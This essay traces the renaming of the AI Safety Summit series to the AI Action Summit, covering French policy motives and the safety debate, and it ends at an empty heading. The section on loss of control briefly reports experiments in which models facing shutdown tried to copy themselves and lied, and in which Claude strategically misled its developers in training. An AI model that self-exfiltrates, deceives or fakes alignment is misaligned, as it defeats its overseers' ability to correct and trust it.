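# The renaming of the AI Safety Summit as the AI Action Summit

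## The summit series and its names before Paris

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second meeting in May 2024 and India the fourth in 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the fifth in 2027. Governments convene these summits and invite AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The results are mostly non-binding statements of intent and voluntary promises.

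France's choice of name bothered people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, reported their concerns a few days before the summit and took the new name as a sign of a "growth-oriented agenda". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published afterwards by the British defence think tank RUSI, described France's rebranding as an unexpected turn for the series. In both accounts, France removed the word "safety" from the name. The sequence of official titles does not fully support this.

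### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The name fairly plainly reflects the purpose British officials gave the meeting. According to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they convened it "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose models of the day, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had argued in a speech on 26 October that better chips and more computing power were advancing AI at unprecedented speed, and that countries that wanted the benefits had to deal with the risks. Participants said there was little time to do so, because they expected considerably more powerful models the following year.

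About 150 people attended. They were particularly concerned about misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. But the agenda was broader than the summit's title suggested, and one of Britain's five objectives was to show what good AI could do if companies developed it safely. Participants also discussed bias, election interference and the position of developing countries, and many wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as risks from the most advanced AI. Britain announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. British officials headed one section of their summary "A time for action", using a word that later appeared in the Paris summit's name.

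The best-known product of the meeting was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of intent with no enforcement mechanism. The European Union and 28 countries, including France, China and the United States, endorsed it. The trade body ADS reprinted the British announcement as *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration* (2023). The signatories accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, and they placed a particular responsibility on the companies that develop such models.

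Britain also launched an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States announced its own the same week. Michael Frank wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the British institute would examine and test new types of AI and share what it learned. The American one would turn an existing government framework for managing AI risk into concrete evaluation steps and technical guidance. Seven leading AI companies agreed to let the British institute test their next models before release.

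The third product was a scientific report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair an international group that would summarize what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) explained that the project was modelled on the UN's climate panel, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. More than 70 experts contributed to the interim version, which recorded disagreement among experts, including over how likely extreme outcomes such as loss of control are.

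The word "safety" was added to the report's title in the same months in which it was dropped from the summit's. British officials first called the report the "State of the Science" report. When they released the interim version on 17 May 2024, in the UK Government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), it had become the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The full version, which its writers presented in Paris, is the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*.

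Some participants at Bletchley thought that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or test models early in training. Participants also discussed an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. They agreed to return to these ideas at what the UK Government called the "forthcoming AI Safety Summits by the Republic of Korea and France". In November 2023, Britain thus expected the Paris meeting to be an AI Safety Summit. Writing after Bletchley, however, Frank noted that Britain had enjoyed considerable freedom to shape the agenda around its own national goals, and that South Korea and France would soon have the same opportunity.

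### Seoul drops the word first

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second meeting, which was smaller and mostly virtual on its first day. They announced it on 12 April 2024 as the AI Seoul Summit. The UK Government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) listed promoting innovation and sharing AI's benefits fairly alongside safety as subjects for discussion. The Korean presidential office gave much the same aims, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month*. President Yoon Suk Yeol said when he opened the meeting that it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity", as quoted in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

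The leaders then wrote the wider scope into the summit's main text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). Its second paragraph calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Ten countries, including France, and the European Union signed it.

*Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by staff at the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, said that "safety" had gone both from the summit's title and as a focal point of the discussions. Many panellists at a parallel event, the AI Fringe, welcomed this because it let them talk about known harms and not only existential risk. The word had gone from the title, but the claim about the discussions is hard to reconcile with the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and the EU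 signed on 22 May. The statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The safety paragraphs name models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission.

Companies also made promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework setting thresholds at which it would judge a risk intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to release the details before the summit in France.

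Seoul therefore showed that a host could take "safety" out of the title and still keep a great deal of safety work in the programme, two changes that Paris combined. The Korean title was also milder than the French one, because it only replaced "safety" with the name of the host city. France was the first host to put a different purpose in the title.

Many people kept using the old name. A Reuters report from late April, *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* (Coulter, 2024), called Seoul "the second AI Safety Summit". The British government described it as the latest international summit on AI safety. This may be why the Korean change drew so little notice, and why the French one later looked like a complete break from the earlier name.

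### When "action" appeared

The story of the French name starts at Bletchley. On 1 November 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology minister, said in her opening remarks that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France the third in a year. The Reuters report ran under the headline of The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). The French presidency was more reserved. Its spokesperson, whom ADS quoted from the British announcement, welcomed the work begun at Bletchley on the risks of certain frontier models and said France would be "happy to host the next in person Summit". The spokesperson gave that summit no name. It would be a mistake to read much into this, since the British announcement used the same neutral phrase. Still, the French presidency did not promise a "safety summit" in that statement, although Britain announced one on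 its behalf. (Neuillé dates France's offer to host to just after Seoul, which is more than six months too late.)

For some months, nobody seems to have used a name for the Paris meeting. In their declaration, G7 ministers meeting in mid-March 2024 referred only to "upcoming international AI summits" in South Korea and France. That month President Macron appointed Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business executive who had just co-chaired France's national AI commission, to organise the Paris meeting. *Sommet pour l’action sur l’IA* (2025), a booklet by the French United Nations association (AFNU), records her appointment and uses the summit's later name. But the association wrote it about a year afterwards, so it is not evidence that the name existed in March. On 12 April the UK Government referred to "a further planned summit in France". On 29 April Coulter reported that France had postponed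 the meeting to 2025, also without using the new name.

The earliest public use of the name "AI Action Summit" found so far, in French or English, is in a British press release of 17 May 2024, though an earlier one may well exist. In the release, the UK Government announced Bengio's interim report and said that the final version should be ready for "the AI Action Summit which is due to be hosted by France". Four days later, in paragraph 9 of the Seoul Declaration, the leaders looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The ministers used the name twice the next day.

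British officials had little reason to withhold the name in April if they knew it. The French therefore most likely chose it, or at least told London, between mid-April and mid-May, within about two months of Bouverot's appointment. This is an inference from the lack of earlier mentions, and a single French memo could show that the name was chosen earlier.

The name was public almost six months before Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, so France did not drop "safety" to suit his administration. Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, used the name again on 26 September, together with the February dates, in a joint declaration (Government of Canada, 2024). The election could still have affected what delegates said and signed in Paris.

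The name "AI Action Summit" was in print before governments met in Seoul, so it was not a reaction to what they agreed there. The plans for Seoul may have influenced it, since the French could see by mid-April that the British had co-signed a title without "safety" in it. The organisers also chose the name before they had settled much of the Paris programme. According to AFNU, the five working groups that prepared the summit's themes began only in the summer of 2024.

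Sunak's government, which had coined "AI Safety Summit", was using the French replacement in May, while still in office, and did not publicly object to it. In the same press release, its officials described Paris as the "next round of discussions on AI safety", so they apparently did not think the new title meant a new subject. Two months later, the American podcast host Tammy Haddad used both names when introducing Bouverot on a Washington AI Network programme (2024). She said France was preparing "its own AI Safety Summit", then mentioned "what they're calling an AI Action Summit". Bouverot gave her own reasons for the word "Action" in that interview.

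### Was it a problem of translation?

French has no exact match for the "safety" in "AI safety". *Sécurité* can mean safety or security, *sûreté* overlaps with both, and *confiance* means trust. A summit on *sécurité* might have sounded to a French audience like a meeting about defence or policing, which may have pushed the organisers towards another word.

The French language probably had little to do with dropping "safety" from the summit's name, because French writers had a usable term for it. In *Déclaration à l'approche du sommet de Séoul sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2024), Imane Bello, representing the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called Seoul a "sommet sur la sécurité de l'IA". The Élysée's official French text of the Paris statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), used the same words for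 Bletchley. Where translators needed to distinguish "safe" from "secure", they wrote "sûre, sécurisée", and the French Foreign Ministry paired the nouns as "sécurité et sûreté". Even a difficulty in French would have been no reason to drop "safety" from the English title, which is the one that appeared in Seoul. The French name, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle*, is a close equivalent of the English.

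Language may have had more to do with where safety appeared in the programme, since the organisers placed "sûreté et sécurité" (safety and security) under the theme *L'IA de confiance* (trustworthy AI). India and Switzerland have since chosen their own titles, which Wikipedia's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists alongside the earlier ones.

| Year | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit |
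| 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit |
| 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit |
| 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit |
| 2027 (due) | Switzerland (Geneva) | AI Summit |

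## What the organisers said the new name meant

The most direct explanation of the name comes from an interview that Anne Bouverot recorded in Washington on 19 July 2024 for the Washington AI Network podcast. She told the host, Tammy Haddad, that people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia wanted a part in AI and would need computing power, data and practical training to get it. Haddad said AI would do less for society if people did not believe it was for everyone, and asked whether that was why France had changed "Safety Summit" to "Action Summit".

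Bouverot did not reject the suggestion, but she gave two other reasons. In her view, the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which keeps people "from being on the front foot". The word "action" was meant to show the public, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

Only the complaint about "safety" explains why that word was dropped. A government that was tired of declarations but still thought safety the right subject might have held an AI Safety Action Summit. A government could also want a more hopeful meeting without caring much about results. In February 2025, Neuillé quoted Bouverot's whole answer as her direct response to worries about the rebranding among people who work on AI safety. He called the interview recent, but it was more than six months old, and Haddad had asked about participation.

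### Fewer promises, more products

Bouverot told Haddad that her top goal for Paris was deliverables, meaning concrete products rather than more statements of intent. She credited the first two summits with bringing people together and producing voluntary commitments, but thought governments had to move on at some point. The Paris summit would take stock of the promises companies had already made and ask for no new ones. She did not want it to be a conversation "for the happy few", and the product she mentioned most was help for countries without large AI industries, under the heading of public-interest AI.

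Haddad objected that with a voluntary commitment "no one's checking", and Bouverot agreed. She proposed technical standards, with companies publishing how far they met them. She also said that the network of AI safety institutes would continue testing AI models, and that governments should publish the results except where national security was involved. Her proposals were more safety-minded than the remark about the front foot suggests. If the Paris summit had followed through on them, "action" could have meant letting outsiders verify whether the promises made in Seoul were kept.

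But elsewhere in the interview, Bouverot doubted that a summit about frontier models or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, would mean much to ordinary citizens. She preferred to talk about what AI could do to detect cancers, change education or limit climate change. The interview was recorded on the day of a large computer outage involving Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, and Haddad asked whether such events put more pressure on her. Bouverot replied that chatbots were "not critical systems". Losing access to one was annoying but would not delay a flight, and special procedures belonged in the industries that use AI. On that view, the danger lies mostly in how AI is applied, so there is little reason to build a summit around the most capable models, as Britain had done.

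The podcast's producers and Axios both emphasised the part about results in their headlines. The producers published the episode on 25 July as *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action beyond "commitments"* (2024), and Axios followed a day later with *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

That same week, Pouget (2024) described a different motive in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He argued that France had given the risks of frontier AI a lower place on the agenda to promote its own vision of openness and innovation. He thought France was at least partly reacting against the American and British habit of treating AI as a security matter. Drawing on a report by the national AI commission that Bouverot had co-chaired, he wrote that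 the French suspected that talk of extreme risk helped to justify rules that would entrench the dominant, mostly American, companies.

She did not say this to her American host, but that doesn't prove Pouget wrong, because a visiting envoy on her way to meetings with the US government had good reason to leave it out. Pouget also thought that simply denying the risks would antagonise allies, because France had signed the earlier declarations about them, and that France needed its own answer.

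### The economic aim comes forward

On 22 January 2025, the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed three objectives for the summit. They were to give many people access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI less harmful to the environment, and to arrange effective and inclusive global governance. The list did not include attracting investment.

In his editorial for the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025), Macron wrote that the summit was "focused on action". He put trustworthy AI first in his list of priorities, presenting it as a continuation of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Bouverot promised "a week of tangible action" and a move "from science fiction to reality". The next four pages advertise France as a place to build AI, citing its engineers, tax credits, nuclear electricity and plans for faster data centre permits. The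 press kit explains the summit's aims only after these pages.

The press kit also complicates what Bouverot had said about voluntary commitments. On safety, the organisers proposed only to take stock of existing ones. But they wanted participants to commit to low-carbon electricity, and they hoped employers and others would make "economic and social commitments" on work at the summit itself. None of these would have been legally binding. If governments had moved beyond voluntary promises, it is hard to see why that applied to safety and not to electricity. Bouverot's best defence is her remark in a magazine profile shortly before the summit that AI companies had "already quite a lot of commitments". After Seoul, that was true of safety but much less true of energy.

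In the same profile she described the change of subject as "broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park". She said Britain had held its summit at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when there had been "a bit of a science fiction moment". She was happy that the mood had changed since then, but denied that France had caused it. In July the objection to "safety" had been its effect on people's confidence, but the new argument was that the fears behind the word belonged to a moment that had passed.

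Bouverot was franker about economics at home. On 5 February she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that the goal had been to make AI more concrete while pursuing an "objectif économique clair" (a clear economic aim), which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She spoke of a third way, distinct from the American and Chinese ones, built on smaller and more specialised open-source models. Pouget had described a similar motive the previous summer.

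Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, asked Bouverot what concrete conclusion she hoped for. Bouverot answered that the summit's purpose was vast and hard to sum up in one point. She said it was to create momentum on each theme, either through concrete action or by advancing consensus, and repeated the aim about the map. This was a looser standard than the one she had set in July, since a summit that only advanced consensus would now count as a success. But she also named two products, a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI.

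No deputy asked why the summit's title no longer included "safety". The closest question came from Michel Guiniot of the far-right National Rally, who asked whether the word "efficient" in the title of a round table echoed Elon Musk's new department in Washington. Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the round-table titles long before, and not for political reasons, but she did not say the same of the summit's name.

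Two days later Bouverot set out societal, economic and diplomatic aims in a newspaper column. In *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, Bouverot (2025) called the summit a unique opportunity for France to show off its AI industry and announce new investments, and warned that Europe must not impede AI "through excessive caution". Opening the meeting on 10 February, she told guests that AI fuelled "immense hopes and, at times, exaggerated fear", according to an AFP report carried by Nukta.

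Macron went furthest, in his speech closing that first day. The text is on a French government website as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He told an audience that included many entrepreneurs and investors that they had "to choose Europe and France for AI", and that this was "exactly what this summit is about". He promised to approve data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, with a fixed timetable and one person in charge. He used "accelerate" or a related word about a dozen times, used "action" only in the summit's name, and never used "risk" or "safety". He said France would keep protecting children and copyright, and left regulation and the public interest to the next day's session with heads of state. A speech to investors could be expected to focus on investment, but his statement of what the summit was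 about is still evidence of what its new name meant.

Observers heard a message about economic opportunity, whether or not the organisers had shifted the meaning of "action" away from deliverables. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, interpreted the word as "AI adoption", which is not how Bouverot had explained it to Haddad. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported a consistent message that the opportunities now far outweighed the threats, and quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the biggest risk could be missing out.

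But the economic aim was not new. In July 2024 Bouverot had described Choose France, the government's yearly event at Versailles to attract foreign companies, and said other countries were asking whether the summit would offer them something similar. She had also planned a day for start-ups and venture capitalists. These plans were then part of the programme, but by February she and Macron were presenting the economic aim as one of the summit's purposes. The emphasis changed more than the substance, and much of that change reflects the audience. A year later, in a New Delhi speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), Bouverot again talked about what the summit had produced. "In Paris, we spoke about action," she said, counting the foundation and the sustainability coalition among the results. Near the end she raised safety, "especially for children", referring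 to age checks and cyberbullying.

### Objections before the summit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, said that people concerned about safety believed the French had downgraded it. He thought it signalled that France wanted to "charge ahead" and would not put obligations on companies that did business there. The organisers replied that safety remained in the programme as one of five themes. But safety had previously been the whole subject, so this was still the demotion Russell had complained of. Bouverot told AFP, in a report that the Taipei Times (2025) printed on the opening day, that the organisers did not want to spend their time "talking only about the risks". French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* quotes her more balanced statement that she wanted to do everything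 possible both to reduce the risks and to encourage good outcomes.

Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, thought France was turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". Bouverot's evidence to the deputies partly supports his view, as does Macron's speech. But his description is unfair to the foundation and to the work on jobs and energy, which would have had little place at an industry fair.

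Some safety advocates liked the word "action". The Future of Life Institute (2025), in recommendations addressed to Macron and Bouverot, thanked them for clearly emphasising it. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, wanted a different kind of action. He told AFP that nobody may build a nuclear reactor outside Paris without first showing government-appointed experts that it is safe, and he wanted the same for AI. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, shared Bouverot's impatience with promises that nobody follows up, and said such commitments "might just be empty words". He wanted to hold companies to the Seoul commitments and get more of them to sign, particularly in China, where only one had done so. These advocates therefore shared the organisers' wish not to meet for the sake of meeting, which did not require dropping "safety" from the name.

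Researchers who study the harm AI already does made most of the case for dropping "safety" from the name. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who had been at Bletchley, called the summit's focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that such concerns had "drowned out" others and gave policymakers little they could act on. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, had made a similar point in London on Bletchley's opening day, when she asked whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for a pensioner. After Paris, a writer defending the French approach in Tech Policy Press argued that the word "safety" in the names of the British and American institutes had led many people to think they were preoccupied with existential risk, when they actually worked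 on weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks.

These are good reasons to widen an agenda, and they support Bouverot's remark about a broader conversation, but not the economic aim. Someone who wants governments to deal with biased algorithms is also asking them to focus on risks, so her complaint about that focus presumably applies here too. When Haddad asked her about bias in July, Bouverot said it was a problem in the real world as well, pointed to the small number of women in AI, and hoped that the photographs from Paris would be more balanced. The Paris programme did include bias and discrimination, but she did not give them as a reason for the new name.

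### Was there evidence of loss of control?

The sharpest disagreement was over loss of control, a central worry at Bletchley that the Paris agenda did not mention. Bouverot explained the omission by saying "there's no evidence of that risk today".

In December 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment in which models faced a fictional threat of shutdown. Several, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and some lied when the researchers asked them why. The same month, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit, reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. Russell said that these were exactly the things people had been writing about for ten years. Both findings came from laboratory experiments, and the attempts at copying in Apollo's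 experiment failed.

Yoshua Bengio argued that recent work gave "very strong, clear, and simple evidence" that companies were building systems with goals of their own. On 6 February he presented the first full International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The report was more cautious. It found broad agreement that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but very wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought such an escape implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

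Judged against that report, Bouverot's statement is defensible if she meant that no AI system at the time could escape its operators' control. But it was too strong as a claim about evidence, because researchers had found some of the behaviour that would make an escape possible. It was also in tension with her own column, published within days, which listed loss of control first among the concerns that AI raises. The two are consistent if the column was reporting other people's fears, which may lack evidence, rather than giving her own judgement.

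The underlying disagreement was about how much proof a government needs before it acts. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus". Bengio, who said he completely embraced the French aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should take preventive measures against a grave danger even before scientists agree about it, as they have done with human cloning. Experts disagreed about loss of control, which was a reason to leave it off the agenda by Bouverot's standard and a reason to include it by Bengio's. Bengio's position is stronger for a summit, because discussing a risk is a much smaller step than regulating it, and France had already agreed at Bletchley that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm.

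Bouverot and Bengio also drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry in January. Bouverot told the deputies that DeepSeek showed open source gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile way into the market. A day later, Bengio said it had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025).

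Bouverot's claim was about February 2025. During 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that some of their models had got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Those incidents fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it would now be hard to say there is no evidence of the risk.

### Reasons given afterwards

The organisers made all of these statements after the name was chosen. Bouverot's interview with Haddad came two months after the name appeared in print, and when she made her other statements, she was defending the summit after critics had attacked it. In the interview she spoke of what "we" wanted, but didn't say who had proposed the name, what the alternatives were or whether Macron was involved in the choice.

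Her two reasons are also not equally believable. Almost any host would claim to want results, so her remark about not just meeting to meet is weak evidence of why France chose the word "action". Her admission that the organisers disliked "safety" is better evidence, because it was likely to irritate the British government and many of the researchers she was inviting to Paris. She could have avoided it by simply agreeing with Haddad, who had just suggested that the new name was about including more people.

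Even if the organisers' stated reasons were sincere, they may have had others. An envoy in Washington would be unlikely to volunteer that France resented American dominance, and a president speaking to investors would naturally say the summit was about investment. But the commission Bouverot co-chaired delivered its report in March 2024, before the name was public and before anyone had asked her to defend it.

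## What earlier French policy papers show about the motive

In September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, the French government asked fifteen experts how to put France at the forefront of AI. Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, chaired the group. According to Sorbonne Université's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), they gave Macron their report on 13 March 2024. The name "AI Action Summit" appeared in print about two months later. The report's English edition, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), came out in May.

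### Fear of falling behind

The members wrote most urgently about economic decline. By their figures, the United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France, or three to four times as much relative to its wealth. Only ten of the world's hundred largest technology companies were European. They feared that France would end up with few AI companies of its own while its other industries lost ground to foreign rivals that used AI better. They wrote that France had to rise to the challenge "or risk losing control of our future". They meant losing control to other countries and their companies, whereas loss of control at Bletchley had meant people losing control of AI systems.

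The commission's members asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, and the items in their plan added up to €27 billion. Aghion told parliament that France had so far committed about €3 billion over eight years. The largest item was €7.7 billion for a European chip industry suited to AI. They asked for €15 million, less than 0.1% of the total, for a public and private system to evaluate AI models. That small share is weak evidence of their priorities, because chip factories cost far more than tests and the members budgeted nothing for supporting open models or monitoring monopolies, two subjects they cared about a great deal.

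### What the commission thought of the risks

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission called the first part of its report "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". Its members said people should be vigilant about AI but not afraid of it. They worried about errors and bias, malicious use, and effects on society such as lost jobs and the concentration of power. They considered an existential threat to humanity "still hypothetical" and said it might never materialise, so it could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

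Pouget wrote that the report largely dismissed these risks as hype. That is a little too strong, because in the same passage the members said that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new dangers. They also expected machines to overtake people in many areas, though gradually. But when they described how that future might go wrong, they wrote about weakened democracies, displaced workers and a few companies taking most of the value. They did not mention a system escaping its operators' control, which was also missing from the Paris agenda a year later.

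The members were much more worried about who would own the technology. One American company held 80% of the market for designing the processors that AI depends on, and three American companies accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud computing. Besides competition law, the members' main remedy was open models, which anyone can download, inspect and adapt. They concluded that these posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. They accepted that open models made disinformation 70% cheaper to produce, but argued that restricting new ones would not help because such models were already all over the internet. That argument is reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it does not cover a much more capable model that nobody has released yet, which was the kind British officials had in mind at Bletchley.

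The clearest link between this worry and safety is a box about American policy. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, President Biden signed an executive order on safe and secure AI. Among other things, it required American cloud providers to tell their government when foreign customers trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The commission thought this would hinder AI development abroad, make economic intelligence-gathering easier and reinforce "American domination". Its members therefore had at least one concrete reason to associate safety rules with American advantage. Pouget remarked that they seemed unimpressed by the reporting duties the order also placed on American companies. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this grievance could have influenced the choice of name but hardly what France did at the summit.

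### The AI Act and Mistral

France had already acted on similar views in Brussels. In late 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding rules for the large models on which other AI products are built. In mid-November, less than three weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing those rules. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Under their proposal, model developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

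Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had lobbied for much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that lawmakers should regulate products, not models. Cédric O, a shareholder and adviser who had been France's digital minister until 2022, also helped the company. Pouget judged that France "almost sank" the Act. In December, negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties for the most powerful models, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, and set lighter rules for many open models. France held out until early February 2024 before accepting the deal. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which made it harder to present the company as Europe's answer to American dominance.

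The episode shows that the French government was resisting binding rules for frontier models well before it named the summit. It does not show that Mistral dictated the policy, because although Germany also had an AI company to protect, Italy took the same position without one of comparable standing.

The commission later described France's position as an attempt to reconcile protection with innovation. Bouverot was conciliatory about the Act once it was settled. At a hearing of parliament's office for evaluating science and technology on 26 March 2024, a deputy asked whether the new law would hold France back. She answered that it had been adopted, and that the task now was to apply it as sensibly and simply as possible (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The commission's report did advise against giving the whole job to a single French "AI Safety Office", but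 its objection was to centralisation, because the members thought each industry's regulators needed to learn about AI themselves.

### Who sat on the commission

The commission included Mensch, O, Yann LeCun (then Meta's chief AI scientist), Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, and executives from Dassault Systèmes and Renault. French critics complained that industry dominated the group and that none of its members was an expert in AI safety.

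The word "dominated" is debatable on numbers alone, because the other members included researchers from public institutes, a law professor and a trade unionist. But three companies that built large models were represented, and all three had an interest in how governments regulated them. The complaint about expertise is harder to answer, because no member was known mainly for work on extreme risks, although Nozha Boujemaa had helped to lead the EU's expert group on trustworthy AI.

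The members described a well-known statement from spring 2023, in which experts compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote instead cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a pause in AI development. On biological weapons, they relied on one study by the American research organisation RAND. A specialist would probably have caught the mistaken citation and might have asked for more evidence on weapons.

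The French Artificial Intelligence Commission did not address these critics in its report, but its description of its methods partly answers them. The government had appointed the members in a personal capacity. They debated every week, heard from some 600 experts and interested parties, and consulted about 7,000 members of the public. These consultations answer the charge that the members listened only to each other, but the complaint about who wrote the conclusions remains, since the people consulted had no vote.

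### Interest, conviction or diplomacy

Pouget thought France was reacting against American and British "securitization" of AI. He connected this with Macron's long-standing call for a European "third way" between the United States and China, in the tradition of Charles de Gaulle, who had kept France at some distance from American leadership. Open technology suited that policy because it gave challengers a way around the dominant American companies. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, before Mistral existed.

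The commission had a similar role in mind for France, as a "point of equilibrium" while Washington and Beijing competed. But its members rejected self-sufficiency as unaffordable and contrary to French values. They wanted France to be strong in a few parts of the industry and to trade for the rest. The third way was more about bargaining power than about keeping American companies out, and the government was relaxed about them too. In its press release of 22 May, *France 2030* (2024), it boasted that the most powerful current models had been trained or developed in France, and listed two of Meta's beside Mistral's.

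Industrial policy is the best explanation of France's conduct over the AI Act, and the makeup of the commission supports it. It fits less well with the commission's most ambitious proposal, a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors check them. A group concerned only with protecting Mistral would hardly have asked for that. The commission also wanted every company that invested heavily in computing power to offer 1% of it to developing countries, although American companies would have provided most of it.

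There is also good reason to think that the members meant what they said about extreme risks. LeCun had publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years, and some people with no shares to protect were also suspicious of such fears. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2025), at Ifri, an independent French institute for international affairs, argued in *Promesses artificielles ou régulation réelle ?* that the technology giants drew attention to distant and sometimes far-fetched threats to hide nearer ones, such as those to intellectual property and tax revenue. Yet she concluded that the world needed more effective regulation of AI. Doubts about extinction do not by themselves lead to lighter rules, so something else must have moved France towards them, and fear of economic decline is the obvious candidate.

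Pouget thought diplomacy was the most promising motive. Many governments were more afraid of missing out on AI than of the technology itself, so openness and innovation would appeal to them more than talk of future dangers. France would have to convince them that it was not just protecting its own companies. The commission's offers to poorer countries fit this account, as does its proposal for an international fund of about €500 million a year for AI in the public interest. At the March hearing, Bouverot called that autumn's gathering of French-speaking countries an important stage in preparing the summit, although she was answering a question about the French language.

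Still, a host can court developing countries without playing down the risks, as Britain had shown with its programme for Africa. Diplomacy is a better explanation for what France offered than for the organisers' dislike of the word "safety". Bouverot and her colleagues most likely disliked it because they sincerely thought the extreme risks were overstated, and because France's position in the industry gave them little incentive to examine those risks more closely.

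### From the report to the name

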